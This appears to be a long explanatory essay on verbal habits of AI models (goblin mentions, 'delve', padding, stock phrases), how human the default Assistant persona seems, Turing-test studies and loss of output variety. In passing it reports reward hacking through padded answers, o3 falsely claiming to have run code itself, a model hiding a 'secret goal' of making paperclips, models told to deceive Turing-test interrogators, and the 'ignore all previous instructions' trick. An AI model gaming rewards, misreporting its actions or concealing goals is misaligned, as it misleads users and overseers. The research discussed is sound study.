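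OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so OpenAI gave it an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction suppresses the words only in Codex and does not change the model itself.

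#### Where the first goblins came from

Some readers objected that this explains why the habit grew but not why it first appeared. A reward can make goblins more common only if the model already mentions them sometimes. OpenAI says the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing it for at least a year, possibly since before the Nerdy setting existed.

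Users had apparently noticed goblins months before a well-known blogger called GPT-5 his "research goblin", which counts against the popular guess that the model picked up the word from him. The first goblins may have come from pre-training, since people have long blamed gremlins for faults in machines. Nobody has published a count for the base models that could test this.

#### Whether a habit stays with one persona

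In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) recreated the goblin habit in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They collected responses from a playful, nerdy mentor persona told to mention a goblin in every one, then fine-tuned the models on these responses under various system prompts.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Models trained only under persona prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the same prompt but only 0.4% under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. The closer a training prompt was to the default persona in a model's internal activity, the more widely the behaviour tended to spread to other prompts.

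Earlier training also affected how the habit spread. When the team first taught models the habit with no system prompt and then continued training under a persona prompt, goblins appeared in 72.8% of answers under that prompt and 68.0% under others. The first round alone had produced 46.4% under other prompts, so the second round added over 20 points there, even though it used only the persona prompt.

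A habit trained into one persona can therefore stay confined to that persona. The spread that OpenAI reports is still plausible, especially if the model's ordinary fine-tuning data already contained mentions of goblins. However, these goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, whereas OpenAI saw the spread during reinforcement learning.

### "Delve" and human feedback

The most famous overused word is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, such as a new virus variant. They kept the words that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote its own versions of abstracts from 2020. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and several forms of "delve". "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020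 to 14.38 in 2024.

These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ChatGPT probably didn't just copy their frequency from its pre-training text. Juzek and Ward also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base model scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, while the post-trained version scored 1.051 and 0.886. Only the post-trained model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, which suggests that the style comes from post-training, though the two sets of abstracts may have differed in more than these 21 words.

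In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

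Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair were based on the same notes and similar in length, but one had many of the words favoured by the post-trained model and the other had few. To resemble the workers who often rate answers for AI companies, they recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

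Preference training can amplify a small bias like this, but not by enough to fully explain the habit. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the reward formula multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.6 for a 52.4% preference, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Raters even seemed to dislike "nuanced". When the abstract with more favoured words contained it, they chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to raters.

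Other parts of post-training could also have contributed. Juzek and Ward say that supervised fine-tuning is not known to cause overuse, but OpenAI later found mentions of goblins in supervised fine-tuning data. Human feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the "delve" style, though how much of the style it explains is unclear.

#### Did the workers' dialect cause it?

One popular explanation, which the journalist Alex Hern gave in *The Guardian* in 2024, is that ChatGPT says "delve" because the word is common in the English of African data workers, particularly in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which their 21 words were especially common. But most of these samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appeared just 0.58 times per million words in the biomedical abstracts from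 2020. At that rate, a sample would contain one example or none, so the check could detect only a large difference between dialects.

The rating experiments don't settle the question either. In the 2024 study, participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without "delve" in the first sentence. Most participants in the 2025 study were African, but Juzek and Ward had removed "delve" and the other best-known AI words from its abstracts. Neither study included a comparison group from Britain or the United States.

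Evidence from other languages makes dialect less convincing as a general explanation. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared short continuations by GPT-4.1 with human news text, using 100,000 prompts per language. According to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian English is very unlikely to be the direct source of those verbs, although preferences learned from English ratings might carry over to other languages.

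Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters may also be skimming unfamiliar text under time pressure and taking scholarly words as a sign of quality. In that case, people doing the same job anywhere might develop the same preference.

### Length and formatting

A model can nearly always lengthen an answer, even when it can't improve it. Reward models may favour features that software can count, so *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models exploit such preferences by padding their answers with repetition, complex formatting and empty phrases.

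*How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, with or without an extra reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B wrote 149 tokens on average instead of 97, and its score rose from 48.6 to 67.0. The paper calls this "verbosity hacking", but the score alone doesn't show how much of the extra text was padding and how much was useful detail.

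Newer reward models don't always score longer responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they could choose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Verbose, after a correction for length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
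| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, did well only when the correct solution was long. After the correction, it did about as well as guessing, so its apparent skill was mostly a preference for length. The other four models did better when the correct solution was short.

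Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes have a similar problem. In 2024, Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, introduced a style adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting influence votes and separates that influence from each chatbot's score. The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from completeness, so it may also remove credit for long answers that cover more.

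Developers have begun to promise shorter answers. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that an August 2026 update was meant to make ChatGPT more direct and its formatting tighter. But when developers correct one bias, training can push the model towards another, a problem named in the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Brevity can also make prose harder to read. Wu and colleagues cite one user's impression that GPT-6 Astra's wording was denser and more tiring than that of earlier models.

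### Measuring and removing stock phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) identifies a model's stock phrases by dividing the frequency of each word or phrase in the model's output by its frequency in human text. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human writing. Ratios can be this large when a word is very rare in human text, and they are a poor guide to how often a reader will see it. The pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was at most 6.3 times as common in the tested models' output as in human writing, but it can appear in writing on any subject.

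The simplest remedy is to ban the first token of an unwanted word. This also blocks innocent words. If the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" affects every word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s),

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.1, the token becomes a tenth as likely, and the model draws again. A soft ban still allows "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries, where the word remains the most probable choice. The disadvantage is speed, because all the backtracking reduces the rate of output by 69% to 96%.

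Paech and colleagues therefore also trained models to avoid the phrases on their own. Suppose a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to add "Elara". Their method, final token preference optimisation, lowers the score of that token and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops adjusting these scores once the alternatives are far enough ahead, and it penalises changes to any other token's score.

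With Gemma 3 12B, this method removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases while writing quality stayed within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimisation on the same pairs removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. The sampler removed every banned phrase and slightly improved quality. Simply banning tokens made the text almost unreadable when the list reached 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 judged the quality, so human readers might disagree, particularly if GPT-5 shares some of the same habits.

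Zhao and colleagues tried to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. While training a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added the penalty

D_KL( f₀(y | default prompt, x) ‖ f_θ(y | default prompt, x) ),

averaged over requests x. Here f₀ is the original model, f_θ the one in training and y an answer. This keeps answers under the default prompt close to the original ones. In Llama, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. A developer could use such a penalty to keep a playful setting playful without changing the default persona, and would not need to know in advance which words will become habits.

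Wu and colleagues recommend separately measuring the share of answers that contain a pattern and the share in which readers judge it unnecessary. The second measurement takes more work, but it would distinguish a goblin in a fairy tale from one in a bug report. They reviewed models available on 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Some users complained of strained metaphors and repeated explanations, while others found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than Opus 5. Most of these reports didn't include full prompts and answers, so they can't show whether verbal habits are becoming rarer.

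## In what ways the default persona is and is not human

Whether the Assistant seems human depends on what "human" means. A tax inspector's letter can sound mechanical although a person wrote it, and an uncle in a novel can be convincing although he never lived. The argument that the Assistant is not especially human has four premises, each about a different sense of the word:

1. The Assistant doesn't use human concepts or express emotions as people do.
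2. Its prose doesn't have the statistical profile of human prose.
3. People can tell it from a person in conversation.
4. No real individual could have its combination of traits.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Human concepts and emotional language

The first premise has the least support. In Anthropic's short summary of the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues write that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" outcome of training. They acknowledge that Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational, warm and empathetic, but say the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

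In the mildest example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. This is weak evidence, because science writers use these phrases so often that a model could repeat them out of habit. Other cases are harder to explain that way. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have made mistakes when copying numbers from the screen by hand.

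The models also express emotions. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and joy after difficult debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Gemini models have also berated themselves at length over coding problems, in one case escalating from "a disgrace" to its profession, family and species to a disgrace to all possible and impossible universes.

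Google had no obvious reason to reward panic that makes a model play worse. Marks and colleagues also know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage such language. They infer that the model is predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would react. A more specific but speculative explanation for Gemini is that Google trained it to be friendly and deferential and to double-check its work, and that people with all of these habits tend to be anxious. Training for warmth could also make a model more emotional in situations the developer never considered, which would make the outbursts partly a side effect of post-training. Comparing a model's reactions to failure after each training stage would help separate these explanations.

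A model's emotional language shows that it has learned when people panic and what they say, but not that it feels anything, since a calm novelist can write a convincing panic attack.

Some of the models' mistakes are much less human. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, though they would hardly persuade a person. Marks and colleagues blame the underlying network for these failures, as they do for miscounted letters. This is a reasonable defence, but it limits the claim, because the Assistant may approach a task as a person would and still fail in ways that no person does.

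The human ideas that the Assistant draws on include ideas about machines. In one test, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a private thought, which warned against revealing its secret goal. It completed the thought by giving its goal as making paperclips, a common example in stories about AI takeover. Internal features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also often active while a model answers users. The evidence against the first premise is therefore strong, but it consists mostly of striking examples, which don't show how often similar behavior occurs in ordinary conversations.

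### The grammar of model prose

The evidence on prose points the other way. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took 12,000 English texts from six genres, including fiction, news, academic writing and transcribed speech. They cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They then gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the real second passage. Removing refusals and unusable answers left 8,290 texts.

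The team counted 66 features of grammar and style that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled to describe how kinds of writing differ. GPT-4o's rates differed from the human rates as follows (the examples are invented).

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Checking the oven, she sighed." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the bread rose surprised him." | 2.6 times |
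| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "Development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "Warm and crusty" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The bread was eaten." | About half |

People use all of these constructions, but GPT-4o uses them in proportions that make its prose dense and full of nouns, even when it is continuing a passage of informal speech.

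Reinhart and colleagues could test the effect of post-training on Llama 3 because Meta publishes both base versions and instruction-tuned versions, which are post-trained to follow requests. The base models used the 66 features at rates close to the human ones, while the instruction-tuned models deviated much more. Model size made little difference. Software given only these features usually distinguished a particular model's text from human text with 93% to 98% accuracy. A simpler statistical method was about as accurate for most models, but only about 75% accurate for the Llama base models, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

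Software can be this accurate even if each feature is a weak clue. Suppose five independent features are each twice as likely to appear in a model's text as in a person's. Finding all five multiplies the odds that a model wrote the text by 2⁵, or 32. Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but software that counts 66 features still has far more evidence than a reader who notices one odd clause.

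Part of the measured difference may come from the task, which favours base models. Pre-training teaches models to continue text, whereas the instruction-tuned models had to treat the same text as a request. Some of the instruction-tuned Llama models' answers began by announcing the continuation.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar result with Biber's method. It found that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human English most closely overall, and that an instruction-tuned model failed completely on some texts.

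#### Tests without a passage to continue

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by describing a situation to each model instead of giving it a passage to continue. They asked seven instruction-tuned open models for conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news. They then measured the distance between 600 human texts and 600 model texts of each kind with the maximum mean discrepancy:

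MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model).

Here k measures how similar two texts' grammatical features are. It is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If the model's texts are as similar to human texts as the texts within each group are to each other, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

Two samples of human writing differ slightly by chance, but the squared distance between them rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Every model's writing was further than that from human writing on all five kinds of text. The models had particular difficulty with conversation, where their versions were less personal and involved than real speech. Including up to three human examples in the prompt helped some models, but none reached the human range.

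When chatbots edit a person's draft, they also change its grammar. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Models told to make only minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. A draft with fewer pronouns often contains fewer arguments from the writer's own experience.

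These differences are not the same in all machine text. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on base models did no better than guessing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of news writing, in which human writers differed more from each other in grammar than from any model, as if the models were an "average" writer.

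The second premise is therefore well supported for the instruction-tuned models in these studies, but much less so for base models. Both main studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots.

### Who passes a Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. In its three-party form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these tests, each lasting up to five minutes, with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers.

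The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B one of two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as the rules and recent news. The longer prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the shorter prompt. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

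| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play the young person | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play the young person | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, shorter prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, shorter prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, shorter prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the character description, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. Without it, they picked out the person in 64% of games, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen had selected the description after trying five prompts on seven models.

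Both prompts told the model to deceive interrogators, so neither tested the default persona. The Assistant normally says it is an AI when asked, and interrogators asked directly in 19% of games. The experiment shows that a model can pass for a person when it stops acting as the Assistant, but that telling it to seem human is often not enough without describing whom to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take".

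#### How interrogators decided

Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains so many descriptions of love and of wind on the face. Interrogators were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried a stock trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But these tactics were rare, and the interrogators who used them may simply have been more skilful.

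Interrogators' verdicts were also more accurate when the reason they gave was a witness's ignorance. The Assistant normally tries to answer every question, but a person is unlikely to know all the answers, so to pass as human a model has to hide much of what makes it useful.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. According to UC San Diego, models passed in the longer conversations too.

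*Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger but easier test, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot instructed to play a character. They correctly guessed which in 68% of all games, but only 60% of games with chatbots.

#### A Finnish test in 2026

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected judges to do better than in the English tests, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave GPT-5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants saw and had it write its own prompt for a convincing imitator. They added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

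In the 36 completed games, judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, and were undecided in three. The study's measure of accuracy is

(correct − incorrect) / all games = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03,

where 1 means that judges were always right and 0 is the result expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 therefore passed by the standard that the researchers had set in advance. Bergen's remark may no longer apply to newer models, though GPT-5.2 did have explicit instructions to work out a role before playing it.

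The Finnish sample is too small to distinguish a convincing imitator from a mediocre one. The 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. On the same scale, GPT-4.5 with the shorter prompt would score about 0.28, because interrogators were right 64% of the time and wrong 36%. The Finnish result is therefore compatible with an imitation no better than the one that failed in English.

Half of the judges began by assessing the language, and many took slang, colloquial word forms or missing punctuation as signs of a person. In rounds that they decided this way, they were wrong more often than right, with a score of −0.35. They did better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings (0.14). They scored highest when they asked about the known weaknesses of language models (0.29), although this could be chance.

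This helps to reconcile the Turing tests with the grammar studies. Reinhart's software had 500 words to analyse and found dozens of small differences in frequency. The Turing test judges read short messages from a model playing a human role and relied on a few conspicuous cues that the model could imitate. Some human knowledge is harder to fake. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

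So the third premise is true of the Assistant in its usual role, if only because the Assistant says what it is, but not of every character the same model can be told to play.

### Claude's tastes and invented past

The fourth premise concerns the Assistant's character. In the essay *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, Guive Assadi collected Claude's answers to questions about its tastes, along with personal details it had made up. Claude's favourite books include Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the novels *Invisible Cities* and *The Remains of the Day*, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. When Assadi discussed a story set in Berkeley, California, Claude repeatedly suggested setting a scene in Caffè Strada, a real café there. It has sometimes claimed to have a Japanese wife and to have met the pseudonymous essayist Gwern.

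Assadi describes Claude as playing an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley who can't decide whether to be a software engineer or a philosophy professor. He has never seen it claim to be a teenage mother or a long-haul truck driver, although its training text covers both.

He doubts that Anthropic chose the café or the books. He thinks the model inferred them from other things it learned about the Assistant, because traits with no logical connection often go together in people. For example, someone who writes "human flourishing" probably reads different books from someone who writes "the improvement of mankind", so training on the first phrase could affect the character's taste in novels as well as its values.

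Assadi found that the amount of information about a character matters too. When he gave a model a 300-word description of a half-French woman from his story, she began talking about wine and cheese for no reason. With the full story in the prompt, the model played her convincingly. He also tried to reproduce a July 2025 incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". He gave a Llama base model part of xAI's published system prompt and sample dialogues based on replies to a post by Elon Musk, who had asked for "divisive facts" to train Grok. The base model gave similar answers about Hitler. It still did so when given a name unlike Grok's, though it took more tries. This supports the claim that a model completes a thin description with a stereotype, but it doesn't show what happened in Grok's training.

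The evidence about Claude is informal. Assadi elicited some of the personal details himself and found others on Twitter, where people are more likely to post surprising answers than dull ones. He says the answers vary between attempts but keep the same general character. One reader suggested that Claude might be recognising Assadi as a Berkeley intellectual from his writing and adapting to him. Researchers could check this by asking Claude the same questions in the styles of many people and counting how often each answer appears. They could test Assadi's explanation by training two copies of a model on the same values, expressed in different vocabularies, and comparing the copies' tastes.

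If Assadi's description is right, Claude's tastes fit together well enough to belong to a real person. Its invented biography changes between conversations, so it couldn't belong to one person. Each detail may be plausible, but together they describe a social type.

#### A person with no past

Apart from these inventions, the Assistant has no childhood, home or career behind its opinions. It usually has time for every user and takes an interest in whatever they bring up. A stranger who never tired of your questions and found everything you said equally interesting would be pleasant at first, but you would soon wonder where she had come from and whether she was hiding something. You would also learn little from her interest. A friend's attention means something partly because the friend could be bored, and you can learn from a friend's impatience that you have told a story before.

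The default persona most resembles a person at work. A good receptionist or therapist is patient with everyone and says little about their own life, and the roles closest to the default persona inside the network are also professional ones. Unlike these people, the persona has no life outside work in which it has favourites or loses its temper.

The description isn't entirely accurate either, and the exceptions make the Assistant more like a person. Claude's distress at repeated harmful requests and Gemini's outbursts suggest that the models' patience has limits. Claude also seems to prefer harmless tasks to harmful ones, as the coin-toss experiments showed.

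Other traits have few human models. Marks and colleagues list some they consider desirable in an AI, such as real uncertainty about its nature, ease with being switched off or modified, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. Characters with these traits are rare in fiction, so Marks and colleagues suggest writing stories about admirable AIs and adding them to the training text. They see Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants, partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character. If developers succeed, they will have deliberately made the fourth premise more accurate.

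### Whether the conclusion follows

The word "especially" implies a comparison, so the conclusion also depends on what the Assistant is compared with. It is far more human than a calculator or ELIZA, because it uses human ideas and emotional language without being told to.

Comparing the default persona with other voices of the same models is a stricter test. Llama's base versions write with more human grammar than its instruction-tuned ones, and interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human about twice as often when it played a shy young person as when it was only told to seem human. By this standard, the argument holds for prose and for passing as a person. It fails for concepts and emotions, because the blazer and the outbursts came from models acting as assistants. It holds only in part for individuality, because one person could have Claude's tastes but not its many pasts.

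## The loss of variety in what models write

A post-trained model's answers resemble one another more than a base model's do. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story starting with the words "Without a goodbye". The three stories they print all open with a woman called Elara who has vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Researchers often call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the answers cluster around the mode, the most probable answer.

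### Four kinds of variety

A model can have plenty of one kind of variety and little of another.

| Texts compared | Example of low variety | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers to one prompt | The same coffee joke every time | Average difference in meaning among several answers |
| One model's answers to different prompts | Jokes about coffee, cats and tax that all work the same way | The same score, using one answer from each prompt |
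| Different models' answers to one prompt | The same coffee joke from rival chatbots | Average similarity between two models' answers |
| Texts by different people who use a model | Essays that could all be by one author | Variance of a style score across many texts |

To compare meanings, software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A common score for a set of texts is D = 1 − (average cosine similarity between pairs), which is 0 if all the texts mean the same. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of N = 500 prompts and calculated

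variety within prompts = (1/N) · Σᵢ D(Oᵢ),

variety across prompts = D(the first answer from each Oᵢ),

where Oᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i. They also counted distinct sequences of words, and used a classifier to check how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another. These scores can disagree, since a model can express one idea in many different words.

### Base models against post-trained ones

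Kirk and colleagues studied summaries of Reddit posts and answers to general instructions, using versions of Meta's first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly reduced the variety among a model's responses to the same prompt. It also reduced variety among responses to different prompts on some measures, though by less. But the models trained this way performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. This early study compared two stages of post-training, so it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed from the base model.

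In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) did include the base model, and chose tasks in which being predictable is a disadvantage. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, one from Meta and three from the open Tülu 3 recipe. Each model picked a random whole number from 0 to 10, 1,500 times. The base model's picks were fairly even. The post-trained versions favoured 7, as people tend to when asked for a random number, and Meta's version picked it most of the time. Seven was also the base model's most frequent pick, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

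The models also played rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probabilities of their next move and countered the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
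| Tülu after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after direct preference optimisation | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Paid judges compared four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The contest was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests how preference training could reduce originality even if nobody dislikes it, because judges who are asked only which poem they prefer will mostly reward the pleasant ones.

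### Why a taste for the familiar narrows the answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a more general explanation. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar, easily processed material and tend to think it truer. If judges share this tendency, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and use an answer's log-probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is. The reward then becomes

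r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model and α the strength of the bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference training gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(α · log π_ref(y) / β) · exp(r_true(y) / β) = π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

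Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Training then raises their reference probabilities to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever judges have any such bias, and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose a model knows three equally good coffee jokes and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3, so each probability is cubed. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by this total gives new shares of about 78%, 17% and 5%. The table shows the results for other powers, again with invented numbers.

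| γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Chance that two users get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 64% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 91% |

The first joke wins without being any funnier. This would explain why Llama's mild bias towards 7 became a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

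The result is stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. Zhang and colleagues calculated typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't directly replace α in the example. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness. If the typical answer was often the clearer one, judges were partly rewarding quality rather than typicality.

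The typicality bias formula raises the probabilities of whole answers to a power. This resembles lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its most likely tokens, although temperature acts on one token at a time. If typicality bias were the only cause of the lost variety, raising the temperature should restore much of it. West and Potts still found the number biases after adjusting for temperature, which suggests that post-training does more than sharpen the distribution.

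### Which training stage removes the variety

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show that much of the loss of variety comes before preference training, the stage at which typicality bias should reduce variety because it is a bias of judges. On a variety score for poems, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons, reduced this to 20.8%, and direct preference optimisation then reduced it to 10.8%. The first drop is larger in points, but each stage removed about half of the remaining score.

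In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety OLMo 3 7B lost across its published training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming and fiction. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, then learned from examples by a wider range of sources. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

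| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
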